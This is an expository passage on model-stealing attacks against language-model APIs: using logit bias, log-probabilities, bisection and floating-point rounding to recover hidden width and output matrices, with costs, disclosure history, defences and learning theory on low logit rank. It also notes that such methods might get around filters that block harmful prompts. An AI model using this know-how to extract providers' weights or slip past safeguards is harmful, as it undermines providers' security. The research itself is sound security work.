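| Token | Logit | Logit with bias | Returned log-probability | Score relative to "roof" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 1 | 11 | −0.3136 | −0.3136 + 8.3136 − 10 = −2 |
| floor | 0 | 10 | −1.3136 | −1.3136 + 8.3136 − 10 = −3 |
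| roof | 3 | 3 | −8.3136 | 0 |
| sofa | 2 | 2 | not returned | unknown |

Each log-probability equals the biased logit minus 11.3136, and this shared number cancels when the learner subtracts one log-probability from another. If y stands for a returned log-probability, z for a logit, B for the bias and R for the reference token, then

zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

The reference token fills one of the K places in each answer, so each query gives K − 1 new scores, and getting scores for all V tokens in the vocabulary takes about V/(K − 1) queries. With V = 100,000 and K = 5, that is 25,000 queries for a single prompt.

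In theory, the learner can get K scores per query by dropping the reference token. The bias is known, so the probability left over for the unbiased tokens is enough to set the scale. But the boosted tokens leave very little: in the example, "mat" and "floor" together have a probability of 0.9997, and with a larger bias the remainder would be lost to rounding. When Carlini and colleagues tested both methods with K = 5, the method with a reference token recovered scores to 23 bits at 0.25 queries per score. The method without it recovered 11.5 bits and took 0.64 queries per score, because the learner sometimes had to adjust the bias and query again.

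Finlayson and colleagues also found that OpenAI's service returned slightly different scores when they repeated a query, perhaps because copies of the model ran on different hardware. They therefore left a second token unbiased, since the difference between two unbiased tokens' scores identifies the copy that answered. Each query then gives K − 2 new scores, and the learner has to keep querying until one copy has supplied the full list. With four copies and K = 5, they estimated 133,000 queries per prompt.

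Even a much tighter interface, which returns only the top token's log-probability and allows a bias of either 0 or −1, reveals some information. In the first section's example, "mat" had a probability of 0.665 and "roof" 0.090. Lowering the logit of "roof" by 1 raises the probability of "mat" to 0.705, and the learner can calculate 0.090 from that increase. Carlini and colleagues needed one query per score but recovered only about 6 bits of each, since lowering an unlikely token's logit hardly changes the top token's probability.

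If the model generates m tokens in response to a query, the interface can return scores at each position. Carlini and colleagues used the bias to make the model repeat one token, which gave them 4m scores per query. This cut the number of queries far more than the price, because customers usually pay by the token. The price per score falls from half a token when m = 1 toward a quarter of a token as m grows.

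### Three budgets

How the number of queries varies with the vocabulary depends on what the learner is trying to recover. A table of scores with one row per token and one column per prompt has rank h, the hidden width.

To find only the width h, the learner needs a block of the table with slightly more than h rows and h columns, or about h² scores. Any tokens will normally do, so this number doesn't depend on the vocabulary size V as long as V is larger than h.

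To recover the whole output matrix, the learner needs the scores of all V tokens on about h prompts, or about hV scores in total. Each additional token adds a row of h weights to the matrix, and finding them takes about h more scores.

Once the learner knows the subspace that contains all the answers, about h scores from a new answer determine the rest. In the four-token model, with scores measured relative to "roof", doubling the score of "mat" and subtracting that of "sofa" always gives the score of "floor". The query in the table above gave −3 for "floor" and −2 for "mat", so a learner who knows this rule can work out that "sofa" scores −1 without a second query.

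The next table gives the counts for V = 100,000 and h = 4,096, with four new scores per query.

| Aim | Scores | Queries | If V doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width | h² = 16.8 million | 4.2 million | No change |
| Whole output matrix | hV = 410 million | 102 million | Doubles |
| One full answer, subspace unknown | V = 100,000 | 25,000 | Doubles |
| One full answer, subspace known | h = 4,096 | 1,024 | No change |

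Finlayson and colleagues, who pointed out the saving in the last row, put the total at about 800 queries because they counted five scores per query instead of four. Either way, the learner first has to find the subspace, which takes as many queries as recovering the whole matrix. But the subspace is the same for every user, so one person could publish it and everyone else would need only the queries in the last row.

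Many full answers are useful partly because they contain clues to hidden text, such as the instructions a company places before each customer's message. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct such prompts from log-probabilities. They estimated that their method would need about 4,600 log-probabilities per generated token for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 100,277 for an earlier method that used the full vocabulary. In tests on open models, they read 100 more scores than the width and chose the tokens at random, because some tokens' rows are almost combinations of other tokens' rows.

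### When the interface returns only the chosen token

An interface can also hide all log-probabilities and return only the output token. If this is always the token with the highest logit after biases are added, the learner can still measure the gap between two tokens' logits by finding the bias that closes it.

In the four-token example, "floor" is 3 below "roof". The learner starts out knowing only that the gap is between 0 and 10. With a bias of 5 on "floor", the model outputs "floor", so the gap is less than 5. It outputs "roof" with a bias of 2.5, then "floor" with 3.75 and 3.125. After these four queries, the learner knows that the gap is between 2.5 and 3.125.

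If the gap is at most B and the learner wants to know it to within ε, this bisection takes about log₂(B/ε) queries per token. With B = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, that is 27 queries per token, or about 2.7 million for a vocabulary of 100,000. Finlayson and colleagues give 800,000 queries for the same figures, which matches a base-10 logarithm, but halving an interval requires base 2. With base 2, their estimated cost of $16,384 for the output matrix of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would rise proportionally to about $54,000.

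The permitted range of biases limits what the learner can find. If each bias must be between −100 and 100, changing the biases of the top token and one other token can close a gap of at most 200 between their scores. The learner can't find the score of a token further below the top one this way. Carlini and colleagues found that for most models and the prompts they used, every token's score was within 100 of the top one.

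### How few queries could be enough

Bisection is inefficient because each query has only two possible outputs and so gives at most one bit of information. If the learner biases many tokens at once, the model might return any of them, and the returned token's biased logit must be at least as high as all the others. Carlini and colleagues kept a lower and an upper limit for each token's logit and tightened them after every query. Their best version chose the biases so that each of the biased tokens was roughly equally likely to be returned. It recovered 18 bits of precision with 3.7 queries per logit, while simple bisection recovered 7.2 bits with 10 queries per logit.

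They also proved a limit on how much better any method can do. Let B be the width of the range in which the logits lie, and ε the largest error the learner will accept in any of them. The number of queries is at least

V · log₂(B/ε) / log₂ V

The proof counts bits. One logit has about B/ε distinguishable values, so learning it takes log₂(B/ε) bits, and learning V independent logits takes V times as many. Each answer is one of V tokens, so it supplies at most log₂ V bits, however the learner chooses the biases. For V = 100,000, B = 100 and ε = 10⁻⁶, each logit requires 26.6 bits and each answer supplies at most 16.6, so the learner needs at least 160,000 queries.

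If users can bias only 300 tokens at a time, each answer supplies about log₂ 300 = 8.2 bits instead of 16.6, and the minimum number of queries doubles. For 18 bits of precision, the minimum is about 3.0 queries per score. The best method used 3.7, about a quarter more.

The bound assumes that the logits are independent and spread evenly over the range. Carlini and colleagues call this unrealistic, since most logits probably cluster around a typical value, which makes each one easier to guess. The logits also stop being independent once the learner knows the subspace. Only about h numbers are then unknown, and the same bit-counting argument gives roughly 6,600 queries instead of 160,000. Finlayson and colleagues note that bisection in that case takes on the order of h·log(B/ε) queries, or about 109,000 for the figures above. A provider that relies on bisection being inefficient therefore has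 less protection than the full 2.7 million queries suggest.

At 3.7 queries per score, finding the width takes 62 million queries, recovering the whole matrix takes 1.5 billion, and getting one further answer takes 15,000. Hiding the log-probabilities multiplies each number of queries by about 15 but doesn't change how it depends on V.

### Rounding can reveal the hidden shift

In exact arithmetic, these methods can't recover the shift common to all logits. But computers round, and the gap between neighbouring representable numbers doubles at each power of two. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) uses this to recover the logits themselves.

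Suppose two tokens have logits of either 30 and 28 or 29.875 and 27.875. The probabilities are the same in both cases. The learner adds 2 to the first token and 4.0000014 to the second:

- In the first case, the totals are 32 and 32.0000014. Just above 32, the numbers that a 32-bit format can represent are about 0.0000038 apart, so the second total rounds down to 32 and the tokens tie.
- In the second case, the totals are 31.875 and 31.8750014. Below 32 the spacing is only half as wide, so the second total rounds up and the second token wins.

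If the service breaks ties in favour of the first token, the two cases give different answers. A learner who knows roughly where the logits lie can recover two of them exactly with at most 52 queries. Chen and Gong searched over two possible ranges and recovered the logits of a small Qwen model in all 384 trials on three widely used serving programs, using about 119 queries per trial on average.

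They also recovered the output matrix of a tiny model with 512 tokens and a width of 64, up to a change of basis. This included the part common to all rows, which can't be recovered from ordinary log-probabilities. Each input took about 14,300 token choices. About 260 of those were for the shift, and the other 14,000 measured differences between logits, at about 27 per token, as the formula for bisection predicts.

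Chen and Gong ran all the servers themselves and kept the conditions fixed. When they changed how many inputs were processed together, the last digits of the logits changed, and so did 15 of 16 recovered pairs. A commercial service that groups many customers' requests may therefore not return logits stable enough for the recovery to work. An owner can also block this leak by subtracting the largest logit from every logit before adding the bias. In the tests, this removed every difference that revealed the shift and left the model's choices unchanged, but it doesn't hide the differences between logits.

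### The 2024 experiments on OpenAI's models

Carlini and colleagues tested the reference-token method on OpenAI models with the company's permission. The costs below are in US dollars, and the matrix figures for the two GPT-3.5 models are estimates.

| Model | Width | Queries for the width | Cost | Queries for the matrix | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Under 2 million | $1 | Under 20 million | $4 |
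| babbage | 2,048 | Under 4 million | $2 | Under 40 million | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | Under 40 million | $200 | Under 400 million | $2,000 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | Under 40 million | $800 | Under 400 million | $8,000 |

OpenAI confirmed the widths. For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also compared each recovered matrix with the real one and found a typical error of 0.0005 to 0.0007 per weight after aligning the two with the best change of basis. They did not extract the matrices of the GPT-3.5 models, to keep those weights secure.

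If ada's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, like GPT-2's, the formulas give 0.26 million queries to find its width and 13 million to recover its matrix, both below the limits in the table. Doubling the width should quadruple the queries needed to find it and double those needed to recover the matrix. The table gives only rounded upper limits, so we can't use it to check those ratios.

Finlayson and colleagues studied a third version of GPT-3.5 Turbo in February 2024 and estimated that their findings cost under $1,000. For a full matrix of width 4,096, they estimated a cost of $512 if the service always gives the same answer and up to $2,724 if it switches between four versions. These estimates are of the same order of magnitude as the $2,000 that Carlini and colleagues estimated for the instruct version. Finlayson and colleagues guessed from the width that the model used about 7 billion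 parameters for each token, because most known models of that width do, but said the total could be much higher if the model activates only some of its parameters at a time.

### Disclosure and what interfaces offer now

In a blog post about the work, Carlini and colleagues say they thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial language models. They notified the affected companies in December and gave them the customary 90 days to respond. Google changed its interface first, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

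Both companies restricted queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities. As Nazir and colleagues described OpenAI's interface in 2025, the bias no longer affected the returned log-probabilities, but it still affected which token the model chose. This ruled out the reference-token calculation but left bisection possible. A user could find the smallest bias that made the model choose a target token, then subtract it from the top token's log-probability to get the target's log-probability.

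In August 2026, OpenAI's documentation still listed both a logit bias, which the service adds to the logits before choosing a token, and a setting that returns the log-probabilities of the output tokens. The documentation specifies the bias as an integer from −100 to 100. If the service enforces the integer type, bisection can locate the gap between two logits only to within one unit, which is far too coarse to recover a matrix. According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, support for options also differs between models, particularly the newer reasoning models, so a given model may accept neither the bias nor the log-probability setting.

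Logit bias is still common elsewhere. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) reports that major programs for running models and several hosted services document it.

### Defences and their costs to honest users

Removing the logit bias would stop all the methods in this section, and Finlayson and colleagues knew of no other way to get full answers from such an interface. Carlini and colleagues were less sure that removing it would be enough in the long run, because other settings, such as the *temperature* (which controls how random the model's choices are), might also reveal scores.

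Customers would lose a useful tool, since they use the bias to ban words, keep output in a required format or imitate fine-tuning. Cohen and colleagues learned one bias for each token and added the same biases at every step of generation. This improved several models on mathematics and reasoning tests without access to their weights. A provider could instead offer a list of banned tokens, which Carlini and colleagues say would prevent their attack. Customers could still ban words, but they could not make small adjustments like those Cohen and colleagues used.

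Forbidding the bias and log-probabilities in the same query restricts honest users less. For example, the method of Cohen and colleagues would still work, because it collects log-probabilities from the unbiased model before applying the bias. But Carlini and colleagues estimated that the combination made their attack only about ten times cheaper, so forbidding it makes recovery more expensive but not impossible.

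A provider could instead limit how many biased queries a user may send for each prompt. If every query reveals five scores, a limit of h/5 keeps the learner from collecting more than h scores per prompt, which is too few to show the drop in the singular values. This has several problems:

- A limit based on the model's real width would give that width away, so the provider has to choose it independently.
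- The provider has to keep a record of every user's prompts.
- An attacker can open many accounts, and catching this means pooling the records of all users, which creates a privacy risk.

Providers could also look for suspicious patterns of queries, but attackers have often found ways around such detectors.

The two teams disagreed about whether providers should do any of this. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical harm in leaking one layer, but they treated it as a vulnerability and argued that companies should design interfaces with security in mind. Finlayson and colleagues recommended no change. They argued that a competitor can't use the width to build a better model, and that customers who know the subspace can detect unannounced changes to the provider's model.

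## Learning a language model's whole behaviour from its logits

The methods above recover at most one layer of a language model, and queries may not determine the layers below it. A learner can instead try to build a model that produces the same texts with nearly the same probabilities, whatever its parameters. This is weaker than functional equivalence because the copy may be wrong on sufficiently rare inputs.

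A common measure of success is the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two models' probabilities. In the first section's example, the original model gives "mat", "sofa" and "roof" probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a copy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the differences are 0.065, 0.055 and 0.010, and the distance is half their sum, 0.065. For whole texts, the sum runs over every possible text of T tokens. A distance of ε means the two models' probabilities for any set of texts differ by at most ε.

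A vocabulary of V tokens gives V^T prompts of length T, too many for the learner to query them all. Without an assumption about how the answers to different prompts are related, any prompt it skips could be the single exception in Angluin's argument.

Tolerating rare errors deals with that exception, but random examples may still not be enough. Suppose a model writes 100 random bits and then a final bit, which usually shows whether a secret subset of the 100 contains an odd number of ones. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can find the subset from random examples if the final bit is sometimes wrong. A learner that can query log-odds needs only 101 queries. It asks for the log-odds of the final bit after 100 zeros, then changes one zero at a time to a one and asks again. The log-odds change sign exactly when the changed bit belongs to the subset. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025)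 show in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* that even a very simple type of language model can contain this problem, so they let the learner query logits.

### A matrix of histories and futures

Golowich and colleagues propose a structure that appears when a text is split in two. Their matrix has one row for each *history*, the text so far, and V columns for each *future*, a possible continuation. Each entry is the logit of one token after the history followed by the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. This is the same centring that removed the hidden shift from log-probabilities, so one query to an interface that returns all log-probabilities fills V entries.

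A model has *logit rank* d if every choice of histories and futures gives a matrix of rank at most d. In this section, d means the logit rank, not the input dimension.

For example, a model with two tokens, a and b, might store a single number that starts at 4. Each a halves the number, and each b reverses its sign. The centred logit of a is this number, and the centred logit of b is its negative. The table shows the centred logit of a.

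| History | No future | Future "a" | Future "b" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| b | −4 | −2 | 4 |
| ab | −2 | −1 | 2 |

Every row is a multiple of the first, so the logit rank is one. A learner who knows this can tell from the first column alone that the row for "b" is −2 times the row for "a". It can then predict the scores after "b" and any continuation by multiplying the scores after "a" and the same continuation by −2.

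If the logit rank is d, the learner needs d basis histories, and the row of every other history is a linear combination of their rows. Golowich and colleagues prove that a language model meets this condition exactly when it can be written as a simple recurrent model whose state is a list of d numbers. Each new token multiplies the state by a matrix that depends on the token and its position, and the logits are a linear function of the state.

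A model that gives the same scores after every prompt has a logit rank of at most one. Its behaviour is therefore easy to learn, even though its hidden parameters may be impossible to recover.

### A narrow output layer does not imply low logit rank

The output layer keeps a model's logits in a subspace of h dimensions, where h is the hidden width. The columns for a single future, such as the empty one, therefore have rank at most h, but the rank of the whole matrix can be higher.

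Suppose a model has only two tokens, a and b, and the centred logit of a is 1 if the second half of the prompt repeats the first half, and 0 otherwise. An output layer of width one is enough for this. When each half is one token long, the centred logits of a are as follows.

| History | Future "a" | Future "b" |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 |

The rank is two. With halves of k tokens, the table has 2ᵏ rows, each with a single 1 in a different column, so the rank is 2ᵏ. Golowich and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a more general argument. Low logit rank is therefore a separate property that researchers have to measure.

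### Measurements on real models

Golowich and colleagues measured it on two OLMo models and on Llama, Gemma and Mamba models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters. All except Mamba are transformers. In the main experiments, they used the beginnings of about 10,000 Wikipedia passages as histories and the ends of about 10,000 others as futures. For each future, they kept only 50 likely next tokens, which gave a matrix of about 10,000 by 500,000.

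None of these matrices has exactly low rank. Their singular values fall gradually, with the i-th roughly proportional to i^(−α). The error of the best rank-r approximation depends on the sum of the squared singular values after the r-th. If α is above 1/2, that sum converges, and the rank needed for a given relative error doesn't depend on the size of the matrix. If α is below 1/2, the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the size. The exponent α was 0.536 for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and slightly above 1/2 for most of the others. It was 0.374 for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model before any training, so the structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

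The exponent is so close to 1/2 that it gives weak support for a small rank. The relative error falls as r^(1/2 − α), or r^(−0.036) for the larger OLMo model. If that law holds for a matrix of unlimited size, halving the error requires a rank about 230 million times as large. Golowich and colleagues also note that the fitted exponent tends to fall slightly as they add histories and futures. A small further fall would put it below 1/2.

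They also measured the error with the *KL divergence*, which counts likely tokens more heavily. It is the average difference between a token's log-probability under the model and under the approximation, for tokens drawn from the model. This error also fell as a power of the rank, and the trend was similar for matrices up to 16 times smaller.

In another experiment, Golowich and colleagues used the relations between rows to generate text. They wrote the row of a target prompt as a combination of the rows of 40,000 other histories. To choose each new token, they sent the model all 40,000 histories, each followed by the text generated so far, and combined its outputs. The 15-token continuations were closer to the model's predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint or of the same model limited to five tokens of context.

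The method still beat these alternatives when the histories were random sequences of tokens. When the researchers fitted the combination using only the scores for the next token, it predicted the first token well but did much worse on later ones. One would expect this if the subspace of the output layer holds too little information about longer continuations.

Golowich and colleagues suggest that such a method might get around filters that block harmful prompts. But in their experiments they found the combination by sending the target prompt itself, followed by various futures. They expect a different model could supply the combination, but they leave this to later work.

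### An earlier theorem for low-rank probabilities

The first general learning theorem of this kind concerned a matrix of probabilities instead of logits. In *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, Liu and Moitra (2024) construct a matrix for each history length, containing the probability of each complete continuation given each history. They call the model rank S if every such matrix has rank at most S. The class includes every hidden Markov model with S states, an older type of language model that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token from each.

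Their learner sends a history and receives one random continuation, without any scores. They call this a *conditional query*. They prove that the learner can, with probability at least 1 − ε, learn a distribution within ε of the original in total variation, using a number of queries polynomial in S, V, T and 1/ε. An earlier algorithm by Kakade, Krishnamurthy, Mahajan and Zhang needed an extra condition that not all such models meet.

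For each history length, the learner stores a *barycentric spanner*, a small set of histories whose rows can be combined, using coefficients of limited size, to give the row of any other history of that length. For each stored history and each possible next token, it also stores the coefficients that express the extended history's row in terms of the next length's spanner. To generate text, the copy keeps the coefficients for the text so far and updates them after every token.

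Small errors can grow at each update. If every step doubled an error of 10⁻⁶, the error would exceed 10²⁴ after 100 tokens. Liu and Moitra prevent this by solving an optimisation problem at each step to replace the current estimate with the closest allowed distribution, as measured by KL divergence. KL divergence has a contraction property that stops the errors from compounding.

Modern language models don't fit the assumption, because two different histories usually have almost no likely continuations in common. For example, if a model reads k tokens and then almost always repeats them, each of the V^k histories has its own likely continuation, so the probability matrix has rank V^k. But each next-token logit depends on only one of the k tokens, so a state of kV numbers is enough to produce the logits. For k = 5 and V = 50,000, the rank is about 3 × 10²³ for probabilities and at most 250,000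 for logits.

### The theorem for approximately low logit rank

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) proves a learning theorem that follows up the same group's logit measurements. A query can be any sequence of tokens, and it returns the log-probabilities of all V possible next tokens. The model has to be close to logit rank d only on average, over histories and futures drawn independently from the model's own texts, with a random token at the end of each. The low-rank approximation must also have factors of bounded size, but the query count depends on that bound only through its logarithm.

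The learner can't store whole rows, since a row has an entry for every possible future. Instead, it builds up a short list of test futures for each position in the text:

1. It starts with one test future per position.
2. It draws many histories from the model, queries them with the test futures, and chooses a barycentric spanner for each position.
3. It draws new texts from the model. For each text, it looks for coefficients that express the text so far in terms of the spanners. The coefficients must agree with one another from each position to the next on all test futures, and none may exceed 2 in size.
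4. It checks whether the same coefficients also agree on futures that are not on the list. If they don't, it adds a future that exposed the mismatch and returns to step 2.
5. If all the checks pass, it stops and stores the spanners and their scores.

The learner solves a linear program to find the coefficients for all positions together, so the coefficients can't grow from one position to the next. Liu and Moitra's optimisation would not work here because turning combinations of logits into probabilities makes the problem non-convex. The finished copy solves a similar linear program for every token it generates, without querying the original model again.

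The loop in steps 2 to 4 ends because each mismatch reveals a direction that the test futures had not covered. In a space of d dimensions, this can happen only about d times per position, up to logarithmic factors, so the learner needs about Td rounds for all T positions.

Each query in this procedure consists of the beginning of one text sampled from the model, a freely chosen token, and part of another sampled text. The learner therefore never relies on the low-rank approximation for strange prompts, where it might fail.

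### Polynomial but far from practical

The theorem promises a copy within total variation distance ε after a number of queries that grows, up to logarithmic factors, as

T¹³d⁴V⁴ / ε⁴

Choosing the spanners takes more queries than any other step. With K rounds and an allowed failure rate η for each spanner, it takes about K⁴TV/η² queries. K is about Td, and η has to be about ε²/T⁴ to keep the total error below ε, so the total is about T¹³d⁴V/ε⁴. Golowich and colleagues reach the same expression in their proof but write V⁴ instead of V in the final theorem, so the theorem's exponent on V may be higher than necessary.

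For V = 50,000, V⁴ alone is 6.25 × 10¹⁸. At a million queries per second, that many queries would take about 200,000 years. The next table includes the other factors, with d = 100 and ε = 0.1, but leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Text length T | Every prompt, V^T | Bound with V⁴ | Bound with V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁴⁷ | 6 × 10⁴³ | 5 × 10²⁹ |
| 100 | 10⁴⁷⁰ | 6 × 10⁵⁶ | 5 × 10⁴² |

Making the text ten times longer multiplies the bound by 10¹³ and the number of possible prompts by 10⁴²³. "Polynomial" describes the bound's slower growth and doesn't mean that anyone could send that many queries.

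These are upper bounds, and far fewer queries could be enough. If the logit rank is exactly d, the equivalent recurrent model has about TVd² unknowns, since it has one d × d matrix for each token and position. Each answer contains at most d independent numbers, so the counting rule gives an estimate of about TVd queries, or 50 million for T = 10. This estimate leaves out the work of finding good histories and handling errors.

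A more basic problem is that the theorem's accuracy condition excludes the models that Golowich and colleagues measured. Let ε_avg be the average error of the rank-d approximation. The theorem can guarantee a distance of ε only if, up to logarithmic factors,

ε⁹ ≥ T³¹d^9.5 V⁴ ε_avg

In their measurements on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, ε_avg fell roughly as d^(−0.1). The right-hand side is then about T³¹d^9.4 V⁴, which exceeds 1 for every d and grows with d. A total variation distance can't exceed 1, so the guarantee is vacuous for this model however many queries the learner sends. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge the gap and ask whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on d.

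They also ran a simplified version of the algorithm on TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories. With rank 4,000, the copy produced sentences such as "Once upon a time, there was a big house, where a family lived". The samples are readable, but they don't show how close the copy's probabilities are to the original's.

### When the interface returns only sampled tokens

A learner can estimate log-probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting the tokens returned, but unlikely tokens require many samples. Golowich and colleagues show that, ignoring logarithmic factors, about e^(2λ)V/ε² samples per prompt are enough for an error of ε if all centred logits lie between −λ and λ. For λ = 10, e^(2λ) is about 490 million.

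Some interfaces let the user raise the temperature, which divides all logits by a chosen number before sampling. A temperature of 10 reduces λ from 10 to 1, and e^(2λ) falls to 7.4. The learner must then multiply its estimates by 10, which also multiplies their errors by 10, so the original errors must be ten times smaller. That requires 100 times as many samples, but the total number of samples still falls by a factor of more than 600,000. Whether a learner can avoid needing exponentially many samples without control of the temperature is an open question.

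### Training a student on the scores

People who want to copy a model's behaviour usually train another model, the *student*, on the answers of the original, the *teacher*. This is called *distillation*. The learner sends prompts to the teacher and adjusts the student's parameters to bring its next-token probabilities closer to the teacher's, for example by reducing the KL divergence. The student has V numbers to match at each position if the teacher returns its full list of scores, but only one example if it returns a sampled token.

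Distillation doesn't require low logit rank, but there is no guarantee in advance that it will work, because the student may be too small or training may end at a poor solution. The learner can test the result afterwards with a lemma from the December proof. For any copy, the lemma bounds the total variation distance between the teacher's texts and the copy's texts. This distance is at most the sum, over all positions, of the average distance between the two models' next-token probabilities, where the average is over texts drawn from the teacher.

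If a student's average distance is 0.001 per token, its 100-token texts are within 0.1 of the teacher's. At 0.01 per token the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. A student that seems very accurate on each token may still differ noticeably from the teacher over a whole text.

A learner who has already recovered the output layer can turn each answer into a hidden vector, up to a change of basis, and train the student to reproduce those vectors too. The similarity of the vectors is a less reliable test of the copy. *Cosine similarity*, a common measure, compares only their directions. In the four-token model from the section on output layers, the hidden vector (1, 2) gives "roof" a probability of 0.64. A student with the vector (2, 4) has a perfect cosine similarity of 1 but gives "roof" 0.86. Even identical vectors wouldn't show that the student has the teacher's weights, since different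 lower layers can produce the same vectors.

The December theorem and the per-token test both concern texts the original model is likely to write, but users may send very different prompts. If prompts of a certain kind make up one in a million of the model's own texts, a copy within 0.01 of the original could answer all of them wrongly.
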